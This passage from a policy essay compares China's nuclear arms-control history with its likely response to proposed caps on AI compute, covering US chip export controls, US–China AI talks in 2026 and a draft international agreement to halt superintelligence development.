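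Isolation did not make India give up nuclear tests it still wanted. When the General Assembly approved the test ban in 1996, only India, Bhutan and Libya voted against it, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. India refused to sign, and in May 1998 it carried out a series of underground tests. It still has not signed, so completing a test series does not guarantee a signature.

### How much the evidence can settle

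With only six episodes to test five explanations, one new document could change the scores. The choice of episodes also affects them. If the table included China's 1997 promise on Iran, American incentives would look stronger as an explanation. If it included the talks that China suspended in 2024, relative cost would look weaker, since those talks would not have limited any weapons.

France is not an independent case, because France and China faced the same treaties in the same years and each watched the other. France's decision to join the NPT, for example, affected when China joined. The end of the Cold War also made restraint easier for both at the same time.

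The explanations also overlap. When Japan froze its aid, China lost both money and standing, and outsiders can't tell which loss mattered more to its leaders. The Foreign Ministry argued for signing in 1996 by citing China's image, economy and long-term security.

China has not opened its top leadership's records on any of these decisions after the 1960s. Much of what outsiders know about the 1996 debate comes from interviews, including some with officials from the Foreign Ministry, which argued for signing on grounds of China's image and won. Army officers or weapons designers might say that the leaders signed because the officers or designers had told them the essential tests were done. The most useful evidence for choosing between the explanations would be a record of what the leaders believed in 1993, when they promised a treaty by 1996. It would help show whether they expected to go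 on testing after signing and were trapped by their promise, or already knew that the tests would have to end and deliberately accepted that.

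## China's position and diplomacy on AI since 2023

China is also a latecomer in AI. Its best models trail the best American ones by months, but it produces about a fiftieth as much AI computing power as the United States.

### Models and chips

Shortly before President Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, Chris McGuire estimated in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* that American AI models were eight months ahead of Chinese ones. McGuire led AI policy toward China on President Biden's National Security Council and had earlier worked on arms control with Russia. He also wrote that the hacking ability of the best models doubles every four months. At that rate, an eight-month lead would make the leading American model about four times as capable at hacking as its Chinese rival. McGuire thinks tighter export controls could extend the lead to 18 or 24 months, which would raise that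 factor to between 23 and 64.

The gap in compute is much larger. McGuire expected China to produce about 2 percent as much AI computing power as American companies in 2026. The United States had roughly the same advantage over China in nuclear warheads in the mid-1990s. But the 2 percent covers only what China makes in a year, and Chinese companies also use foreign chips. They buy some under license, rent others in data centers abroad and, according to McGuire, smuggle in more through third countries. The gap in the compute Chinese labs can use must therefore be smaller than fifty to one, though outsiders cannot easily tell by how much.

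China is much closer in models than in chip production, partly because it has foreign chips and partly because a lab in second place can learn from the leader. McGuire accuses Chinese companies of "distillation", which means training a model on a stronger model's answers so that it gains some of the same abilities with much less computing. American companies also use a lot of their compute to serve customers, which adds to their lead in chips without improving their models.

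### The rule on overseas data centers

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. The best chip China can now buy under license is Nvidia's H200, according to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, quoted in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Chinese companies have ordered few H200s. Bessent attributes this to China's effort to build its own chip industry, which he thinks is many years behind. Companies that could rent better chips abroad also had little reason to buy H200s.

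A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 is meant to end such rentals. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls, says the purpose is to stop companies from using data centers in third countries to get around existing restrictions (*BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology*, 2026).

According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's guide *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), an exporter needs a license for advanced chips if it knows they will go into a data center that provides "significant" compute to companies with headquarters, or a parent company, in China and certain other countries. The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", which multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each operation.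 An H200 scores about 15,800, so about 760 of them would reach the threshold, far fewer than the many thousands of chips that leading labs use to train their models.

The rule counts data centers that work as a single network as one, so a Chinese customer cannot avoid it by dividing its work among linked sites. It also requires licenses to send the chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, except for companies headquartered in the United States. Data centers that already provide this much compute to Chinese companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a license.

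McGuire lists remote access to compute among the loopholes that have weakened the American controls. If the rule closes that loophole, Chinese labs could have less compute, and their models may fall further behind American ones.

Beijing objected before the rule took effect. At a press conference on November 17, 2026, Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun accused the United States of "overstretching the concept of national security" and called the rule economic coercion (Chinese Foreign Ministry, 2026). Chinese commentators also argue that more restrictions will only push Chinese companies toward self-sufficiency (Asia Times, 2026). They may be right in the long run, but the strength of Beijing's protests suggests that the restrictions are doing harm now.

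### China's principles and the first talks

Xi Jinping announced China's Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023, a year after the first broad American chip controls. It holds that all countries have an equal right to develop and use AI, whatever their size, strength or social system. It opposes technological monopolies and "unilateral coercive measures", an obvious reference to the chip controls, though it does not name the United States. It also calls for AI to remain under human control and for UN discussions on a new international body. These are broad rules of conduct and a demand for access to the technology, and none of them would limit how powerful a model China or anyone else could build.

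American and Chinese officials held their first government talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. McGuire, a former American official who argues for tighter chip controls, writes that Washington sent technical experts to describe the greatest shared dangers, and that Beijing sent diplomats who complained about the controls. This is one side's account, but the complaint matches what China says in public.

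In November 2024 Biden and Xi agreed that a human, not an AI system, would always decide whether to use nuclear weapons. Neither country can verify that the other follows this rule of conduct, and both gave up little by agreeing to it, because neither government had shown any wish to let a machine decide. McGuire considers the agreement sensible but doubts that it is a model for harder ones. He thinks the United States and China would not willingly give up any other military use of AI.

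In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization at a conference in Shanghai, and China published an action plan on AI governance. The plan includes safety measures, but it also calls for countries to build more data centers and computing capacity and to help developing countries do the same. At the same conference a year later, China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, most of them in the developing world, according to Asia Times.

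### "Super intelligence" and a channel for incidents

Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May 2026 that their governments would hold talks on AI. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) quotes China's Foreign Ministry describing the two countries as "leading AI powers" that need to work together. Later that month, an assessment published by Fudan University (2026) called the long-term prospects for cooperation promising.

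China and the United States held the first session of their AI dialogue in September, as part of their trade negotiations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). This setting suits China because its negotiators can raise chip controls, a trade issue, in the same meetings. McGuire had urged Washington to keep export controls out of any AI dialogue.

After Xi's visit to Washington later that month, both governments announced a regular dialogue and a communication channel for AI incidents. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) describes the dialogue's purpose as exchanging views on "AI-related risks and benefits", and the White House used nearly the same words. The White House announced that the two leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, but Xinhua's announcement calls it artificial intelligence throughout.

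Neither government has defined what counts as an incident. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reports that before the summit the United States had proposed an alert system for incidents that threaten national security. It is unclear what each country would have to tell the other, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026).

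China took only a few months to agree to this channel, although it has shown no interest in giving the United States regular notice of missile launches. The channel's vagueness probably helped, because without agreed reporting duties Beijing can decide each time whether to reveal anything. A launch notice reveals specific information about a country's forces.

The United States and China disagree more openly about international rules. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, wrote after the September summit that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". A month later the Chinese foreign minister, Wang Yi, called on the two countries to "jointly discuss globally applicable rules and standards", according to Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026). At the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen in November, Trump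 again opposed global regulation of AI (EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026)).

### Two accounts of Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, the day the rule on data centers took effect. *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xinhua, 2026) reports that Xi said the two countries should coordinate against AI safety risks and ensure that AI "always remains under human control". Xinhua's longer Chinese-language account adds that Trump named super intelligence, farm products and energy as areas for more cooperation.

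The next day, Bessent described a more specific result, telling CNBC that the two presidents had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that involve AI. Neither of Xinhua's accounts mentions such an agreement, though Xi's remark about human control is broad enough to include it. Bessent first spoke of "any military decisions" and then of "major military actions". The second phrase would leave out many uses of AI, such as choosing targets for a single drone. Udinmwen (2026) points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how the agreement would work.

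Fu Cong, who had rejected three-way nuclear limits in 2020, spoke on the subject at the United Nations a few days later. According to the Chinese state magazine *Banyuetan*, he said that AI and unmanned systems could keep the peace or make conflicts worse, depending on whether people used and governed them responsibly.

The evidence that Trump and Xi also agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI is weaker. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports the agreement but does not attribute the phrase to either man. It adds that they discussed superintelligence without defining it. Xinhua's accounts do not mention guardrails, and the declaration that Trump and Xi issued with Putin the same day has no point on AI.

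| Date | Measure | Main effect |
|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | Global AI Governance Initiative | Broad rules of conduct, and wider access to technology |
| May 2024 | Geneva talks | Discussion only |
| November 2024 | Human control of nuclear use | A rule of conduct |
| July 2025 | Action plan and proposed cooperation organization | Mostly sharing technology |
| September 2026 | AI dialogue and incident channel | Exchange of information |
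| November 2026 | Humans in military AI decisions | A rule of conduct, by the American account |
| November 2026 | "Minimum guardrails" | Unknown |

### What China has said about compute

None of the measures with known content limits compute or model capability. Xi's published remarks in Shenzhen, Wang's in October and the Foreign Ministry's response to the chip rule neither propose nor reject a ceiling on compute. This omission is weak evidence of Beijing's views, because the Trump administration opposes international controls on AI and has given Beijing no reason to take a position. When the ministry discussed chips, it treated them as something the United States was unfairly withholding.

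In October 2023, Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua University signed a statement with Western researchers at Ditchley Park, England, that urged governments to monitor large data centers. Enforcing a compute cap would require some such monitoring, though monitoring does not itself limit compute. Yao and Zhang were speaking for themselves, so their signatures are not evidence of official policy.

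### Do chip controls help or hurt the talks?

McGuire believes that China sees AI safety talks as a way to get American technology and will not negotiate seriously while it thinks it can catch up. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, a 2025 essay, argues instead that the controls have blocked progress on international safety rules, which cannot work without China, and that the fear of losing a race could lead either country to attack the other's data centers. It also cites a network of Chinese AI safety organizations that debuted at a summit in Paris in February 2025 as evidence that China has something to contribute.

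Events in 2026 do not fully support either view. The United States tightened its controls three days before the Shenzhen meeting, and Xi still called for coordination on AI risks, so the controls have not stopped China from talking. In 2024, by contrast, China suspended nuclear talks over American arms sales to Taiwan. China also accepted the dialogue and the incident channel without any published American concession on chips, which counts against the claim that it only wants technology. But these measures required China to give up almost nothing, so they do not show whether it would negotiate seriously about a limit.

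China's AI diplomacy resembles its nuclear diplomacy. In 1963 it responded to the test ban by proposing a plan for every country and accusing the leading powers of protecting a monopoly, and it has made similar arguments about AI since 2023. It has also accepted AI measures that do not limit its capability, as it did when it joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty and when it agreed in Shenzhen to a dialogue on nuclear risk. The large difference is that Washington helped write international nuclear rules and pressed China to join them, while on AI it rejects such rules and restricts China's access to chips on its own authority. China can therefore call for global AI rules with little risk that Washington will propose rules that limit both countries.

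## What the nuclear record predicts about a cap on AI compute

Washington has never offered China a cap on compute, so any prediction has to start from proposals by outsiders. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American nonprofit, wrote the most detailed one, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They want governments to stop anyone from building superintelligence, or AI much smarter than humans at every mental task, until researchers know how to control it, which they think could take decades.

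### The draft agreement

The draft would ban any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP. A developer could start a run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP only after on-site American and Chinese inspectors had approved it in writing. Smaller runs would need no permission. A separate ceiling of 10²³ FLOP would apply to further training of existing models.

These numbers are low. By the draft's arithmetic, 1,000 H100s, which are Nvidia AI chips, could reach the banned level in about twelve days. By mid-2025 developers had trained 50 to 100 models above that level, including the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, which was trained with three times the compute limit. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of similar proposals, describes two that would let only an international laboratory train models above 10²³ or 10²⁴ FLOP.

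Scher and colleagues chose a low limit because better training methods cut the compute needed for a given ability by about two-thirds each year. After three years, a training run at the limit could produce a model that would have needed about 27 times as much compute at the start. They would therefore also ban research into better training methods and better AI chips.

Every member would have 120 days to declare all chip clusters more powerful than 16 H100s (which cost about $500,000 in 2025) and put them under continuous monitoring. Owners could keep running existing models. The United States and China would start as the only members of the governing council, and each could veto its decisions.

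Much of the agreement would appeal to Beijing. China would be Washington's equal from the start, whereas others wrote the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The council could order an inspection of a suspicious undeclared site only by consensus, so China could block one alone. To block an inspection under the 1996 test ban, it would need 21 other members of that treaty's council to withhold their votes. The training limit would also hurt the leader more, because a lab with ten times the chips could no longer use them to train a bigger model. Scher and colleagues admit that their agreement would give up the American lead.

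But the leading country would keep the models it had already trained, much as the nuclear powers kept their test data. The ban on chip research might also stop China from learning to make chips as good as those American companies already buy. The draft restricts "advancements" in making AI chips but doesn't specify whether catching up counts as one. China would probably refuse to sign until the text protected its right to reach the current level.

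Other provisions touch on old Chinese grievances. As a last resort, members could sabotage or bomb data centers in a country trying to build superintelligence. American officials drew up similar plans against China's nuclear program in 1963. Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, so under the proposal it would accept inspections through a separate arrangement, as it already does for its nuclear plants. China put Taiwan ahead of arms control in 1965 and again in 2024. A country that left the agreement would have to give up or disable its chip clusters, and Beijing would reasonably ask who could make the United States do that.

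Scher and colleagues also describe how to reach the full agreement in stages. The United States and China would begin by promising not to be the first to use AI in cyberattacks on power grids, banks, hospitals and election systems. Later, each country would notify the other before major training runs and disclose where its data centers are. China has asked for nuclear no-first-use promises since 1964, so it would probably accept the first step. Advance notice of training runs is more like notice of missile launches. China exchanges such notices with Russia and told the United States about its 2024 test flight, but it has not agreed to notify Washington regularly.

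### A leader with 100 units and a follower with 10

The draft mainly limits training runs, but governments could also limit how many chips a country has. *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, an American essay, estimates that the United States has about ten times as much compute as China. Suppose a leader has 100 units of compute and a follower has 10.

| Design | Leader | Follower | Who gains |
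|---|---|---|---|
| Halt on new chips | Stays at 100 | Stays at 10 | Depends on how fast the follower would have grown |
| Common ceiling of 200 | May add 100 | May add 190 | The follower, if it can get chips |
| Common ceiling of 50 | Gives up 50 | May add 40 | The follower |

The ceiling of 50 applies to both countries on paper but binds only the leader at first.

The halt looks like a pure case of the freeze effect, but whether it hurts the follower depends on export controls. The essay cites projections of how much compute each country would add in 2026, made by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank. The United States would add 31 times as much as China if nobody smuggled chips, 10 times as much if smuggling continued at its usual rate, and about twice as much if Washington allowed direct sales of advanced chips to China.

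If the leader in the example adds 100 units in a year, the follower would then add about 3, 10 or 50. The leader's advantage would grow to 15 to one, stay at 10 to one or shrink to about 3 to one, respectively. A halt would therefore keep a follower that could not get chips from falling further behind, but it would stop one that could get them from catching up.

China also has to think beyond one year. According to the same essay, China expects to need about ten years to catch up in making chips. A halt of two or three years would do it little harm if it could keep building factories, but a permanent halt would make trying to catch up pointless. AI chips also last only a few years, so both countries would need replacements. China would want a guaranteed supply, because otherwise the United States could let China's ten units wear out.

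Under the ceiling of 200, a leader adding 100 units a year would have to stop after one year. A follower adding 10 a year would take 19 years to reach the ceiling, but one adding 50 a year would take less than four. Beijing would therefore have good reason to treat chip sales as part of the bargain.

### What the explanations predict

The table applies the five explanations of China's nuclear record to each design.

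| Explanation | Halt on new chips | Ceiling of 200 | Ceiling of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relative cost | Refuse, unless export controls have already stopped China's growth | Accept | Accept |
| Image and isolation | Refuse, unless most other countries have joined | Accept if others do | Accept |
| American incentives and pressure | Accept only in return for chips | Accept, more readily with chips | Accept |
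| Learning | Accept if experts persuade the leaders of the danger | Accept | Accept |
| Struggle | Refuse | Look for a trap | Accept, but doubt that Washington will comply |

China would most likely refuse a halt today. It lacks the chips it considers essential, and refusing would not isolate it while the Trump administration also opposes international controls. It would probably accuse the United States of protecting a monopoly, and propose an end to chip controls and rules for every country, negotiated at the United Nations. It might add that the country with the most compute should cut first.

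China would probably agree to negotiate over the ceiling of 200, since it would give up nothing for years. The hard bargaining would be over inspections and chips. Judging by the test ban talks, China would accept routine monitoring of declared sites more easily than surprise visits to undeclared ones. It would resist accusations based on American intelligence and ask that an international body control the monitoring equipment. It would also want the United States to sell it enough chips to reach the ceiling.

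Beijing would welcome the ceiling of 50 and might propose something like it, because since 1982 it has asked the largest nuclear powers to cut first. Washington would almost certainly refuse, so China's enthusiasm would reveal little. It would be more useful to know what China would promise to do once the leader had cut. In the nuclear case, China made its own condition vaguer in 1988, just as a cut by half began to look likely.

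### Beijing's answer to a slowdown

China has already responded to a proposal close to the halt. On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, head of the American AI company Anthropic, published an essay calling for a worldwide slowdown in frontier AI. Stan (2026), in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*, reports that Amodei also asked Washington not to sell China powerful chips or the equipment to make them, and to crack down on smuggling and remote access to data centers.

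Beijing dismissed the plan as a Cold War script. On 14 September, Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun called the American discussion "fear-mongering" that would hamper global AI governance, according to *Trump and Xi not likely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting* (2026). The News International's *Does China agrees with US AI safety fears?* (2026) quotes Lian Jye Su, an analyst at the research firm Omdia, calling AI a "core sovereignty capability" for China. It also reports that Beijing quietly released its own updated AI risk framework.

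Beijing reacted to the 1963 test ban in much the same way. But Amodei does not speak for a government, and on the day of Guo's statement Trump wrote that the only guardrail the United States needed was a strong and smart president. China therefore lost nothing by refusing. Amodei also combined the slowdown with a chip embargo, so we cannot infer from Beijing's answer how it would respond to a slowdown that came with access to chips.

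### Would a wider gap make China negotiate?

McGuire had predicted that Beijing would refuse. He argues that China's leaders worry more about falling further behind than about dangerous models, and will reject any real constraint while they think they can catch up. He considers three ways to change this. Washington could let China catch up and hope it then behaves well, wait for an AI disaster to frighten Beijing, or tighten export controls until the gap is wide and growing.

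McGuire recommends the export controls. He thinks that if China were far behind and afraid of American AI, it would see even modest limits on the United States as a gain. It would have little leverage, and it would probably keep its promises for fear that the United States would use its superior models to catch it cheating.

Part of this argument makes sense, because a follower that cannot get chips gains if the leader stops too, but the nuclear record mostly doesn't support the argument. China stayed out of numerical limits when the United States had 47 warheads for each Chinese one, and again when the ratio was 11 to one. In 1963 China had no bomb and faced a real risk of American attack, but it denounced the test ban and built a bomb. It accepted a real restriction in 1996 after finishing its most urgent tests, not after losing hope of catching up. The Soviet Union likewise agreed to limits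 on missiles only once it had about as many as the United States.

McGuire could fairly reply that China never thought its nuclear position was hopeless, because a few surviving warheads might deter an attack. But to get China's signature under his plan, the United States would also have to limit its own AI just after winning a larger lead, when it would have less reason to do so than today. *The Window Before the Workarounds* (2026), an American student's essay in China Focus, argues, drawing on the political economist William Norris, that no amount of economic pain makes a state give up an interest it considers existential. If Su is right about how Beijing sees AI, more pressure will probably lead China to build more chip factories rather than sign a treaty.

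### Would China sign in order to cheat?

Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, start from the opposite premise, that China strongly wants AI arms control. In their view, China is behind, so it would gain by slowing everyone else while it tried to speed up. They also expect it to cheat. American law would make American companies obey a treaty, they argue, while the Communist Party would make sure that Chinese companies did not.

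Dodge and Hochberg describe China's proposals well, since the 1963 disarmament plan, the 1982 offer and the repeated requests for no-first-use agreements would have restricted the United States more than China. But their account does not explain China's refusals. A government that planned to cheat could have signed the 1963 treaty and tested anyway, or accepted Trump's three-way limits and hidden some warheads. China instead spent decades refusing limits, which suggests that it expected breaking a promise to do it serious harm. It also rejected Amodei's plan to slow the leader, although the chip embargo may explain that rejection.

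Still, the ring magnets sold to Pakistan and the alleged nuclear test of 2020 are reasons to doubt that China would fully keep a promise. A compute agreement would leave many ways to cheat, because companies and local officials could hide small clusters much more easily than a large data center. A secret national project would be more dangerous but harder to hide.

If governments can track chips well enough to keep them from China, they can count many of them for a treaty. Dodge and Hochberg say that Washington should deny China chips rather than try to cap AI, which they say nobody can usefully inspect or limit. Denying chips also requires officials to know where they go. Dodge and Hochberg's article mentions three men whom Singapore charged over servers containing restricted Nvidia chips, and at least eleven Chinese entities that sought access to such chips through cloud services. In *Arms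 Control for Artificial Intelligence*, Lamberth and Scharre see limits on computing hardware as one possible way to verify an agreement.

McGuire uses "arms control" mainly to mean limits that would bind China, while his two opponents use it to mean limits that would bind the United States. China has usually refused limits on itself and proposed limits on the United States, so both arguments contain some truth. Both sides also recommend nearly the same policy, tighter export controls, but they disagree about whether it should lead to an agreement.

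### A danger to the country that builds it

The designers of the draft agreement think that rivalry matters less than either argument assumes. They argue that no country can win a race to build something nobody can control, so a ban would protect each country from its own developers as well as its rival's. David Abecassis, one of the four designers, compares the agreement to the defensive military coalitions that former enemies have formed against an urgent common threat. In 2025, the four acknowledged that neither Washington nor Beijing was worried enough to agree.

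Some Chinese experts share the concern. Leading American and Chinese AI researchers met in Beijing in March 2024 and issued a statement on "red lines". Building on it, the China Focus essay proposes that no AI system should improve itself without human approval, help design weapons of mass destruction or carry out cyberattacks on its own. It also notes that both governments have signaled concern about losing control of AI. These red lines would restrict what AI systems do rather than cap compute, so China could accept them without settling for second place.

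Radioactive fallout is the closest nuclear precedent, because it endangered the countries that tested as well as everyone else. It helped lead the United States and the Soviet Union to sign the 1963 test ban treaty. China kept testing in the atmosphere until 1980 and promised to stop only in 1986, by which time it could test underground. Despite the shared danger, China did not give up atmospheric tests while it had no substitute for them.

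Fallout, however, was a much smaller danger than the one the draft is meant to prevent. A Chinese leader who believed that a training run might kill everyone would gain nothing by finishing it first. This difference from nuclear weapons makes China more likely to accept a cap, and it could outweigh all the other differences, but only if China's leaders believe the danger is real. The American essay on the AI race argues that most of them do not, because they seem willing to stay a year or two behind while concentrating on robots, factories and other applications.

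### Other ways that chips differ from warheads

China is less likely to accept a cap on all its AI chips than a cap on warheads. Warheads have no civilian use, but AI has so many that Lamberth and Scharre compare it to electricity. China fought for the right to peaceful nuclear explosions when it had little practical use for them, so it would fight much harder for civilian AI. Inspection is another obstacle. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control, because its military and civilian forms are often identical, and inspectors who looked closely enough to tell them apart would see military and economic secrets (in Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, 2025). A cap on only the largest training runs would be easier for China to accept, because companies could keep using existing models.

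Other countries can also deny China the chips it needs, whereas by 1964 China was making its own bomb material, which Washington could not take away. Today the United States could offer chips in return for a limit, which would improve the chances of a deal. The hope of buying American reactors helped persuade China's nuclear industry to support the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Denying chips without offering any probably makes agreement less likely, since China responded to the loss of Soviet aid by building the bomb itself. China would also worry that Washington might accept a limit and later stop selling, so it would ask for equipment to make its own chips. Under the draft, either country could veto that.

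China is also less likely to accept a freeze because nobody knows how much compute is enough. A few hundred warheads that can survive an attack give a country some security even against a rival with thousands. In 1996, Beijing apparently decided that it had what it needed from nuclear tests. It cannot easily decide the same about compute, because a one-year lead in AI might matter little or might be decisive. But James Fearon, in the same volume as Vaynman and Volpe, argues that even very advanced AI would not allow a reliable first strike against a well-prepared nuclear power. If China's leaders agree, their growing nuclear arsenal might make a lag in AI easier to accept.

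Models also spread far more easily than bombs. Anyone can copy a model whose developer has released its weights, the numbers that make it work, and a lab can train its own model on a rival's answers. A freeze on chips would hurt China a little less because some of what American labs have learned would reach it anyway. The spread of models also gives both governments a reason to keep dangerous ones away from terrorists, an interest even McGuire accepts they share. China joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which mainly restricted other countries, before it accepted a ban on its own tests. It may likewise accept rules on releasing dangerous models before a cap on its compute.

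### Predictions that events could prove wrong

| Condition | China's likely response |
|---|---|
| Washington proposes a halt and keeps its chip controls | Refuse, and propose global rules |
| Washington proposes a high common ceiling and sells China chips | Negotiate, and bargain hard over inspections |
| Washington asks only for advance notice of large training runs | Delay, or ask for something on chips or Taiwan |
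| China can make most of the chips it needs, and nearly every other country has joined a cap | Sign, after a last series of large training runs |
| A serious AI accident frightens the leaders of both countries | Accept a temporary halt sooner than the nuclear record suggests |

The safest of these predictions is that China would refuse a halt, because most of the explanations support it and China's response to Amodei was consistent with it. The prediction about an accident is the least certain, because China has never had a nuclear crisis with the United States comparable to the Cuban missile crisis.

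China and France both completed a last series of nuclear tests before signing the 1996 test ban. A compute cap announced two years in advance would likewise give every lab, including American ones, a reason to train its largest model before the deadline. Negotiators would do better to freeze the size of training runs during the talks, though China would probably object to that freeze more than to the final treaty.

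The nuclear record would be a poor guide if China accepted a halt while American chip controls remained in force and its own factories were still far behind. It would also be a poor guide if Washington offered a high cap on compute, along with chips and modest inspections, and Beijing refused even to discuss it.
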